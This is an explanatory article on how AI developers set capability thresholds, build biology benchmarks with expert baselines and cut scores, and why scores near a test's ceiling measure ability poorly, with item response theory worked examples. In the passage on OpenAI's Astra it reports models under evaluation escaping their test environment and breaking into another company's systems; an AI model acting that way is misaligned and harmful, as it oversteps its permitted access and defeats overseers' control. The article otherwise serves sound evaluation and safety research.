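# Capability thresholds near the top of a benchmark's range, and why they are hard to forecast

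## Capability thresholds, test scores and ceilings

A capability threshold is an AI developer's written description of an ability that would require stronger safeguards for any model that has it. A typical example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers can't determine whether a model has such an ability by inspecting it directly, so they test it and often compare its score with that of human experts on the same questions. Experts often do well on tests in their own field, which puts the score used for comparison near the top of the scale, where a large difference in skill makes only a small difference in score. This makes it hard to forecast when a model will cross a threshold and hard to recognize when it has.

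### Safety policies and their if-then form

Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety policies, which are public documents about how a company will test its most advanced ("frontier") models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a policy by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

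Most of the commitments take an if-then form, in which a developer must have particular protections in place if a model has capability X. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on this approach. It lets a company prepare for a danger without slowing its current work because of abilities that no model yet has. The protections required depend on how dangerous X is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold can't be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies, and for halting development in eight.

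For the "if", take a threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It concerns AI systems that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now standing in the way of new chemical and biological weapons. Picture a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs. To design and deploy such a weapon, the team would ordinarily have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. If it can use the model instead, the model is over the threshold. Anthropic then plans to take the protections it already runs against simpler weapons, such as automatic filters and controls on who gets access, and extend them to a wider set of uses. (Since February 2026 it has kept its own plans apart from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry.)

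That wording describes a group of people and what they could do, without mentioning a score. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, compares such a threshold to a gate set at some height. Every actor arrives with part of a ladder, built from money, training, equipment and materials, and the model adds rungs. The same model can lift a well-funded laboratory to the gate while a lone amateur remains far below it.

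A developer has to turn a threshold described in terms of people and their resources into something it can measure, and lawmakers and regulators have begun pushing developers to do this. In the texts that METR reproduces, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so there is always a next threshold to watch for. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

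### An invented test of 100 questions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could stand in for one of those specialists. It can't ask the model to build a weapon, so it writes 100 short-answer questions about why difficult laboratory experiments fail and how to rescue them. Each question is called an item, and a correct answer earns one point. The items, answer key and marking rules together make up a benchmark, which the developer can give in the same way to every model it trains.

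A score of 80 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the developer pays twenty specialists to take the test too. Their average score, 92, is the expert baseline. The developer could instead have used the best individual score, say 95, or the 90th-percentile score, and a model might match the experts by one of these standards but fall short by another.

Next the developer picks a cut score, the score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. It picks 92 because a model that answers like a specialist might be able to do a specialist's job. The test doesn't determine this number, and a more cautious developer could choose a lower one to give itself more time.

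Four of the 100 items are broken. Two have a wrong answer in the key, one refers to a diagram missing from the file, and one has two defensible answers, of which the key accepts only the weaker. A flawless respondent would lose all four points, so the ceiling, meaning the highest score the test can in practice yield, is 96. If a model scored 99, its developer should suspect that it had seen the key, since that is the easiest way to reproduce the key's mistakes.

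Dynamic range is the span of skill over which a test's score still changes noticeably. If the developer trains seven models, each more skilled than the last by the same amount, their scores might be 26, 48, 70, 85, 91, 94 and 95. Each of the first two steps adds 22 points, but the final one adds only one, because the later models already answer almost every sound item correctly and have few left on which to improve. On these figures, the dynamic range ends around the fifth model. The specialists score 92, just past the end of it.

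Experts score 92 and the ceiling is 96, so only four points separate a model that equals the experts from one far beyond them. A model that makes half as many mistakes as the experts on the sound items scores 94. A model that makes none scores 96, whether or not it could also answer a thousand questions that no living specialist can. According to the research group Epoch AI, real benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, meaning that the best models' scores bunch together near the ceiling.

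### Why anyone forecasts a crossing

Forecasting matters because safeguards against a dangerous ability take months to build. If a developer instead waits to test each model once it exists, the model may already have that ability before work on the safeguards begins.

A list from October 2024 gives some idea of the work. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the protections it was then preparing for models that cross its thresholds. Around the deployed model there were to be four layers:

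- access rules that depend on who the user is;
- classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers as they stream past;
- slower monitoring after the fact;
- a procedure for patching jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions.

The security plans included seventeen more items, such as decoy model weights to catch intruders and sweeps of the premises for listening devices. Anthropic already had many of these measures in place, but the rest would take longer to install than the week between a test result and a launch. OpenAI likewise set out stronger safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold for biology.

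On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practices tasks for reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads had stopped until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, making Astra the first model the company had placed at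 that level.

A good forecast would not have saved all of this, because one incident alone prompted much of the security work. OpenAI had disclosed in July that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But a company that had foreseen Astra's abilities six months ahead could have built the secure environments before it needed them. Forecasting too early can also waste money, because monitoring on this scale is expensive and the model may turn out to be harmless.

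Testing more often helps only up to a point. Anthropic at first ran full rounds of tests every three months, but found that this schedule led to rushed work and lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. Its original policy also called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of training, so that a reassuring result would stay valid for a while as models grew. In the October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, because its techniques did not allow it to predict the abilities of larger models with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was small as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

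Another approach is to tie commitments to a quantity that is easier to predict than a test score. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and pass each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan points out that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore predict its next model's loss to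 several decimal places and still be unsure how the finished product would do on 100 questions about failed experiments.

### When the score arrives, and what it shows

Two separate things are uncertain here, and it is easy to run them together. One is when a model will reach the cut score.

In the series of seven models, a forecaster who has seen scores of 48, 70 and 85 would expect the next model to score well above 92, but it scores 91. Because the gain has shrunk from 15 points to 6, the forecaster may then decide that progress is stalling, yet the following model scores 94. Skill rose by the same amount each time. To predict when the score would pass 92, the forecaster would have needed to know how fast skill was growing, how the score flattens near the top, and where the top is. A developer may not know where the top is until somebody checks every item and finds the broken ones.

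It is also uncertain what reaching the cut score shows. A score of 94 could come from a model slightly better than the average specialist, or from a much stronger model that missed a couple of items. Even clearly outscoring the specialists would only show skill at answering questions, while Anthropic's threshold is about a team completing a weapon. CSIS reports two findings that illustrate the difference. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones, but there is still a gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out that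 no written test can measure.

Reducing one of these uncertainties need not reduce the other. A developer could predict to the week when its model will score 92 without knowing whether that score means the model has crossed the threshold. Even with a test on which 92 is conclusive evidence of the ability, the developer could be wrong by a year about when the model will reach that score.

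## How a written threshold becomes a score on a test

Several steps lie between a feared harm and a verdict on a model. Each rests on an assumption, and a mistake in any of them affects the final score. Anthropic's tests for biological weapons are a good example because the company publishes most of the steps.

### From a feared harm to a cut score

The harm here is an attack in which someone with ordinary scientific training makes a known pathogen and releases it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted users, contains the matching capability threshold, CB-1. A model is over it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background. (Anthropic's threshold for replacing scarce specialists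 is CB-2.)

Describing the danger this way assumes that a lack of know-how is what stops would-be attackers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) give two reasons skeptics doubt this. Laboratory work depends on manual skill that people acquire only by practice, and making a virus takes an expensive laboratory that is hard to assemble unnoticed. If those are the main obstacles, a model could provide everything a virologist knows and still add little to the danger. Ho and Berg grant the objections some force, but add that quite a few people may already have access to such laboratories, and that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles.

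Next comes the choice of test. Anthropic uses three automated ones for CB-1:

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks how to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, often with an image.
- In two long-form virology tasks, the model plans the whole process of acquiring a pathogen.
- In a DNA screening task, the model designs fragments that should assemble into a virus and also get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders.

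These tests all run on a computer, so relying on them means assuming that a model that scores well would also be useful to someone working in a lab. Anthropic no longer trusts that assumption for the DNA task and plans to drop the task. The task's marking rules may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would never yield a functional virus.

The three cut scores are set in different ways. For the long-form tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable but does not tie that number to any human result. For VCT, the cut score is the experts' average, 0.221. Using that average assumes that a model that answers the test questions as well as a virologist can also advise as well as one, and that the people who took the test are typical of the experts an attacker would want to consult. The DNA task has two levels of concern, and even the lower one requires a design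 that meets all five marking criteria for each of ten pathogens.

Finally, the developer has to assume that the measured score is close to the best the model can do. If refusals are marked as wrong answers, they look the same as ignorance. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused. Formatting can also hide ability. In the tests reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models, the instructions used a placeholder beginning with a dollar sign to show where the chosen letters should go. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the marking software treated their answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it.

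Mythos 5.1 passed the cut scores on VCT and both long-form tasks but met all the DNA criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1 and kept the matching protections in place. It calls its cut scores "benchmarks of notable capability", so passing one is only evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, but developers don't always do so. Anthropic judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell how high a number would have changed the decision.

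### Why expert scores tend to land high

A test needs an answer key, and the usual evidence for an answer is that specialists agree on it. If specialists disagree on a question, the writer has to drop the question because nobody could defend the marking. The remaining questions are the ones specialists answer alike, so specialists do well on them by construction.

Screening questions by whether specialists' answers match the key can greatly raise the score that other specialists get on the test. Suppose a writer drafts 150 questions. On half of them, specialists match the key 95% of the time. On the other half, where practice differs between laboratories, they match it only 40% of the time, so they average 67.5% on the whole draft. Three specialists then try every question, and the writer keeps those on which at least two of them match the key. About 101 questions remain, and a new group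 of equally skilled specialists would average 81% on them. If the writer keeps only the questions on which all three match the key, about 69 remain and the average rises to 91%.

Multiple choice raises the baseline further, because experts gain points by guessing or by eliminating bad options. Giving each expert only questions in their own specialty also raises it. This is a fair way to measure what specialists know, but it means a model has to match every one of them in their own field.

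### Expert baselines on real tests

ProtocolQA fits this account well. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that the research organization FutureHouse released in July 2024. Test-takers are asked how to fix errors that were introduced into published laboratory protocols. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, and OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 75% by September 2024. At most 21 points remained above the expert score, and fewer if the answer key contained mistakes. Ho and Berg counted the LAB-Bench tests that developers use as largely saturated by June 2025. They also doubt what ProtocolQA measures, since a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

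OpenAI then changed the format for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), using a version in which 108 of the questions ask for a short written answer instead of offering options. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took it, and their median score was 42%. They were not the original experts, so the format may not explain the whole 37-point drop, but the subject matter had hardly changed. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below that median. In the summer of 2025, a developer could have reported either that models were near the top of ProtocolQA's range or that they still trailed the typical expert, depending on the format.

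Test makers have since moved further toward written answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientists' requests to AI agents, reports that Laurent and colleagues revised LAB-Bench in 2026 with free-response tasks in more realistic settings. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows that the company was still using its short-answer ProtocolQA that October.

The table below also covers the RNA task, a design exercise that Anthropic uses for CB-2. The table's most recent VCT result comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, the biosecurity group that developed VCT with the Center for AI Safety.

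| Test | Expert baseline | Cut score | Practical ceiling | Latest model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | None given | 0.80 | Not reported | Claude Mythos 5.1: 0.81 and 0.87 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | About 79% | None stated; experts serve as the comparison | Not reported | o1-preview: 75% (September 2024); largely saturated by June 2025 |
| ProtocolQA, short answer | Median 42%; consensus 54% | None stated; both baselines serve as comparisons | Not reported | All models in OpenAI's 2025 comparison: below 42% |
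| RNA design task | Scores of 57 participants | 75th percentile; best participant | Not reported | Claude Mythos 5.1: above the 75th percentile on both measures |
| VCT | Average 22.1% | 0.221 | Not reported | Claude Opus 5: 0.55; Mythos 5.1: 0.58; Mythos 5: 0.59; GPT-6.2 Astra: about 0.61 |

Only one expert baseline in the table, for multiple-choice ProtocolQA, is near the top of its scale. The cut score for the long-form tasks is just as high, but Anthropic did not derive it from experts. Expert-based cut scores are therefore high on a common kind of test, but not on all tests. The same experts can score almost anywhere on the scale, depending on how the test writer selects and marks the questions.

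When the practical ceiling is unknown, a score of 0.87 on a long-form task could be 13 points below it or already at it. If disputed answers capped scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) at, say, 70%, the best models would already be most of the way to the ceiling, while the experts would be less than a third of the way.

Results close to a cut score also warrant caution. When Anthropic updated its software for running VCT, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and both models stayed well above the VCT cut score of 0.221. On the long-form tasks, a much smaller shift would take Mythos 5.1 from 0.81 to below the cut score.

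### Why virologists average 22% on a virology test

On VCT, expert virologists averaged 22.1% even though they could use the internet and answered questions only in their own sub-areas. The score is low partly because the question writers wanted practical knowledge that people learn in the laboratory and can't find online, so searching helps little. Virologists also work on different viruses with different methods, and one may never have met a problem that another deals with every week.

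The marking is also strict. According to Reflection AI's account of VCT-v2, the 2026 update, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a respondent gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image.

The marking rule has a large effect on VCT scores, as some rough arithmetic shows. If a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is q⁷. The experts' average of 22.1% then corresponds to q = 0.806, or about four statements in five. Mythos 5.1's score of 58% corresponds to q = 0.925. Judgments about one experiment aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But if VCT gave credit for each statement, the same answers would produce an expert baseline of about 81% and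 a model score of about 93%. The experts would be near the top of the scale, and the gap would be 12 points instead of 36.

All-or-nothing marking can't fully explain the low expert baseline on VCT, because the baseline is even lower on World-Class Biology, another test from SecureBio, which doesn't mark that way. Respondents write out their answers, and in Reflection AI's version a jury of three models marks them against an expert-written rubric. Biologists with PhDs averaged below 14%, while the best model that Reflection AI tested, Kimi K3, scored 47.9%. On two other SecureBio tests, which use the same kind of marking as VCT, the median expert scored below 33% in molecular biology and below 31% on human pathogens, again on questions matched to each person's field. VCT is therefore one of several SecureBio tests on which experts do badly.

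When writers keep only the questions on which experts agree, the expert baseline rises much more if those experts answered the questions unaided than if they only checked the proposed answers. Virologists wrote and reviewed the VCT questions. A reviewer who finds a proposed answer sound confirms the key, which raises the practical ceiling, but that reviewer, or a virologist from another laboratory, might not have produced the answer unaided.

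A low baseline leaves plenty of room to measure models that are better than the experts, but models also pass the cut score early. Current models score more than twice the expert average on VCT, so reaching the cut score no longer distinguishes one new model from another. A developer may want such an early warning, but this cut score came from how virologists happened to score.

### Average, percentile or best expert

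Choosing a different expert score can change the cut score a lot. On OpenAI's short-answer ProtocolQA, the experts' consensus score was 54%, twelve points above their median score. For TroubleshootingBench, another of its laboratory tests, OpenAI set the cut score at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%.

Suppose expert scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The 75th percentile is about 57 and the 90th about 63. In a sample of 57 people, the best score is typically around 73. If a model gains ten points a year, setting the threshold at the best expert's score instead of the average delays the crossing by more than two years, even though the model and the danger are the same.

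The best score also depends on how many people the developer recruits. On the same curve, it would typically be about 69 among 20 experts and 80 among 500. Luck also plays a part, because the top scorer out of 57 probably did better than they usually would. As the sample grows, an average or a percentile stabilizes, while the best score keeps rising slowly.

The wording of the capability threshold gives some guidance on where to set the cut score. CB-1 is about helping amateurs, and an ordinary specialist's advice might be enough for that, so the average specialist score is a reasonable choice on VCT. CB-2 is about replacing one of a small number of world-leading people, which calls for a standard near the top of the human range. A cut score can also be based on something other than human performance. On another CB-2 test, which involves predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble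 correctly, Anthropic uses the score of an existing protein model applied in a simple way.

### The RNA task and its human comparison

Anthropic ran the RNA task with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Participants receive RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment, but nobody tells them what the experiment measured. They have to work out how sequence relates to score, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno has not published the data, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

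The human scores come from 57 people whom Dyno has tested since 2018, drawn from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours for running tools, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Dyno scored the models and the people with the same rubric. The prediction score measures how closely the predicted ranking of sequences matches the true one, and the design score is the measured function of the best sequence proposed.

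Anthropic set two cut scores, the 75th percentile of the participants and the best participant's score, and compares each with the model's average over its attempts. It has since found other measures that separate recent models better, but it kept the cut scores on the original ones. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile in design and the 90th in prediction, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best participant. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the American job market. That conclusion is more generous than its own rule for the higher cut score, which uses the average rather than the best attempt. Anthropic also describes success on the task as necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences.

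Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card have criticized the comparison because they estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They calculate that one million tokens cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices, while a research scientist in this field earns the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power, so the reviewers suspect the test understates what Mythos 5.1 can do. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, publish scores at several budgets or justify the current limit.

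The budgets look about equal in hours but very unequal in money. Money seems more relevant for CB-2, since a team with millions of dollars wouldn't stop at $50 of computing.

Anthropic also tried a larger budget of 24 hours of tool time and two million tokens, and gave each model eight marked reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure under these conditions. This suggests that the standard conditions do not bring out its best work, but Anthropic changed the budget and the information together, so the result can't show how much the extra computing contributed. The human participants had no such reports, so their scores don't show how people would have done under the same conditions.

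The reviewers still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, because that judgment rests mostly on weaknesses experts found when working with the model. Their criticism also applies to the human participants. World-leading specialists don't design sequences in three hours from unlabeled data, and the 57 participants would probably also have done better with a month and a laboratory. The cut scores measure how well people do on a short exercise, so raising only the model's budget would change what it means for a model to match them.

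## Why scores near the ceiling say little about ability

The seven models in the invented test of 100 questions improved by equal steps, although their scores rose by smaller and smaller amounts. To call those steps equal, a developer needs a measure of skill that keeps rising after the score has flattened. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, have had one since the 1950s, called item response theory (IRT), and exams such as the GRE rely on it. A developer can also use IRT to calculate how precisely a score measures skill. A score of 95% measures it much less precisely than a score of 50%.

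### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT treats a test as a series of separate contests between a test-taker and an item. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply to language models, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

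When a is 1, the unit of the scale is the logit, and the distance between ability and difficulty is ln(P/(1 − P)). Gaining one logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. A model with even odds moves to 2.7 to 1, and its chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 73%. A model with odds of 19 to 1 moves to about 52 to 1, and its chance rises only from 95% to 98%.

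This formula gives the seven models' scores, which range from 26 to 95. The models' abilities are one logit apart, from one logit below the difficulty of the 96 sound items to five logits above it.

Because θ can't be observed directly, software estimates it from many models' right and wrong answers. It searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most probable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

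The formula also makes a strong assumption, stated in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026): a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. Real models have uneven strengths. On the eight safety benchmarks, one common factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, while three factors explained 77%. A single θ therefore suits a test of one narrow skill, such as rescuing failed experiments, better than a collection of unrelated tests.

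### How much one answer reveals

A question is most useful when the answer could go either way. If a model has a 99% chance of getting an item right, seeing it succeed should hardly change anyone's opinion of it. Statisticians measure this usefulness as Fisher information, which for one item is

I = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1, an item provides 0.25 units of information if the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, 0.0475 if the chance is 95%, and 0.0099 if it is 99%. One item at 50% therefore provides about as much information as 25 items at 99%.

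Information adds up across items. The standard error of θ, roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, equals one divided by the square root of the total information, so halving the error takes four times as much information.

If every item has a = 1, the total information also equals the slope of the score curve, which is the increase in expected correct answers per logit of ability. A flat curve therefore means an imprecise estimate of ability, because a large change in ability barely moves the score.

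### One hundred items of equal difficulty

The simplest case is a test of 100 sound items that all have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1.

| Score | Ability above the items' difficulty (logits) | Total information | Standard error of ability (logits) | Standard error of the score (points) | Points added by one more logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 23 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 16 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 12 |
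| 95% | 2.9 | 4.75 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

As a model's score rises from 50% to 99%, the test's information about its ability falls by a factor of 25, and the standard error of the ability estimate grows from 0.2 to 1 logit. A developer would need about 2,500 items of the same kind to measure the 99% model as precisely as this test measures the 50% model.

The standard error also understates the uncertainty in high scores, because it treats errors in both directions as equally likely. For a model that scores 99 out of 100, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 8.3 logits above the items' difficulty. At the lower end, the model would get one item in 18 wrong, and at the upper end about one in 4,000.

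A score of 99% is consistent with a wide range of abilities, which matters when predicting how the model will do on harder items. On an item five logits harder than those in the test, a model at the lower end of that range would have about a 10% chance of success, and a model at the upper end a 96% chance.

### The error bar that shrinks

This is easy to miss when looking only at percentages, because the error bar on a percentage shrinks near the top. The standard error of a score on n items is √(P(1 − P)/n), which for 100 items is 5.0 points at a score of 50% and 1.0 point at 99%. A test that gives one model 50 ± 5 and another 99 ± 1 has measured the second model's ability five times less precisely, though a reader could conclude the opposite from the error bars.

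The error in logits is the error in points divided by the slope of the score curve. As the score rises from 50% to 99%, the error in points shrinks by a factor of five but the slope shrinks by a factor of 25, so the error in logits grows by a factor of five. On this test the product of the two errors is always 1, as the table shows, so whenever one shrinks, the other grows.

The usual standard error can also fall to zero at the top of other scales with a fixed maximum. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a version of IRT in which ability has an upper limit, called mastery, where success is certain and the usual standard error is zero. The paper calls this zero an artefact and uses a different measure of uncertainty.

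The error in points is still the right one for some purposes. For example, "99 ± 1" is a good answer for a company that wants to know how often a model will fail at tasks just like those in the test. But capability thresholds mostly concern work harder than answering test questions, and for that the error in ability matters more.

### What wrong answer keys do to precision

The calculations so far put the ceiling at 100%. For a test with broken items, IRT adds one more quantity, d, the highest chance of being marked correct that any model can reach. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, gives the information formula for this case. If nobody scores by guessing, it reduces to

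I = a²P(d − P)² / (d²(1 − P))

The term (d − P)² goes to zero as the score P approaches the ceiling d. If on average 4% of items can never be marked right, d is 0.96. A score of 95% on 100 such items then gives 0.21 units of information about ability, about 1/23 of the 4.75 units it would give if every item could be marked right. The standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.46 to 2.2 logits.

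Much of this loss comes from not knowing how many broken items a particular test contains. The 4% is an average, and any one test of 100 items might have two broken items or six. A model that scores 95 missed three sound items if the test has two broken ones, and none if it has five. Once a developer has checked every item and found exactly four broken ones, it knows that the model got 95 of the 96 sound items right. The score then carries 4.8 times less information than on a sound test, but the check has more than halved the standard error, to 1.0 logit, without adding any questions.

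The number of broken items also changes the apparent distance between two models. Scores of 93 and 95 are 0.36 logits apart if every item is sound, 0.53 if two are broken and 1.12 if four are. A developer who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether a two-point gain is a minor improvement or more than a full step in the series of seven models.

Checking the items helps only if the errors belong to particular items, as they seem to on many benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to estimate a separate ceiling for each of about 19,000 items. Nearly two-thirds of the items had a ceiling above 0.999, while those with wrong labels formed a separate group near the level that guessing would produce. Some models also match wrong labels more often than others. One model, trained to judge other models' answers, matched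 78% of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel detected on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included those labels.

Marking errors are different because they can affect any correct answer. In *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025) studied software that marked written answers to eight reading questions from PISA, the international school assessment. On one question, the software rejected so many correct answers that even the best reader could expect credit only 58% of the time. They also found a larger standard error for the test as a whole. Correcting the answer key would not have helped. If a marker rejects 4% of correct answers at random, the full 23-fold loss applies, even when every item is sound.

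Marking errors and flawed questions have put the ceilings of physics benchmarks far below 100%. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that leading models had apparently failed. On PHYBench, the marking software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. With that marking, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After the reviewers changed the marking and removed flawed questions, all three scored between 87% and 91%, so little of the original 20-point spread came from differences in physics ability.

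The corrected PHYBench scores are probably a little generous. The reviewers checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so any wrong answer key that it matched stayed in the test. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, mostly avoids this bias because the reviewers kept 49 of the problems and repaired 29 of them. After the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. The original 61% had looked like the middle of the scale but was much closer to the practical ceiling.

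### Why a perfect score gives only a lower bound

If a model answers all 100 sound items correctly, IRT has no best estimate of its ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. A model five logits above the items' difficulty has a 51% chance of a perfect score. At seven logits the chance is 91%, and at ten it is 99.5%. Software that searches for the ability that makes the result most probable will therefore keep raising its estimate without limit.

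A perfect score puts a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A model less than 3.5 logits above the items' difficulty would have under a 5% chance of achieving a perfect score, so the developer can be fairly confident that a model with one is at least that able. This lower bound is about the same as the ability one would estimate from a score of 97.

Real data can produce ability estimates with no finite value. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares 1,253 estimates of individual models' abilities in individual subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers excluded one more estimate because of "separation", the statistical term for answers that make an estimate infinite.

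Many analysts avoid the problem by assuming in advance how abilities are spread. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This always gives a finite estimate, but the estimate for a perfect score depends heavily on the assumption. If the bell curve is centered on the items' difficulty, a perfect score on the 100-item test gives an ability of about 3.4 logits, slightly below the lower bound of 3.5. With a standard deviation of 2, the same answers give 4.5.

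Such an assumption may still be better than none. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* reports simulations of adaptive tests, which choose each item based on earlier answers. When the simulated tests relied on the most probable value alone, the error among high performers tripled.

### Tests that mix easy and hard items

No real test has 100 items of equal difficulty, and a few very hard ones can keep a test useful long after models have mastered the rest. Suppose a developer replaces ten of the 100 items with items four logits harder. A model whose ability matches the new items will score about 93. The standard error of its ability is 0.49 logits, compared with 0.75 for the same model on the original test. Gaining another logit would now add 3.3 points, where it would have added 1.1 before. (A developer who cares about one particular cut score can go further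 and choose the items to suit it.)

Hard items raise the ability a model needs to reach a given score, but they don't make that score a more precise measure of ability. If every item has a discrimination of 1, a test whose items vary in difficulty always carries less information at a given score than one whose items are equally difficult. At a score of 93, the standard error is 0.49 logits on the mixed test and 0.40 on the original. In the extreme case, 95 items are trivial and five are far beyond any current model. Every model then scores 95, and the developer learns almost nothing about any of them. The standard error of 0.46 in the table is therefore the lowest possible for a score of 95 on 100 sound items with a discrimination of 1.

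On the mixed test, ten hard items supply about 60% of the information about a model whose ability matches their difficulty. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this concentration is general. In their formal model, an item distinguishes best between AI models when its difficulty matches the current frontier, so as models improve, more of a test's value comes from its hardest items. Those items are also the most expensive to write, because few experts can write them.

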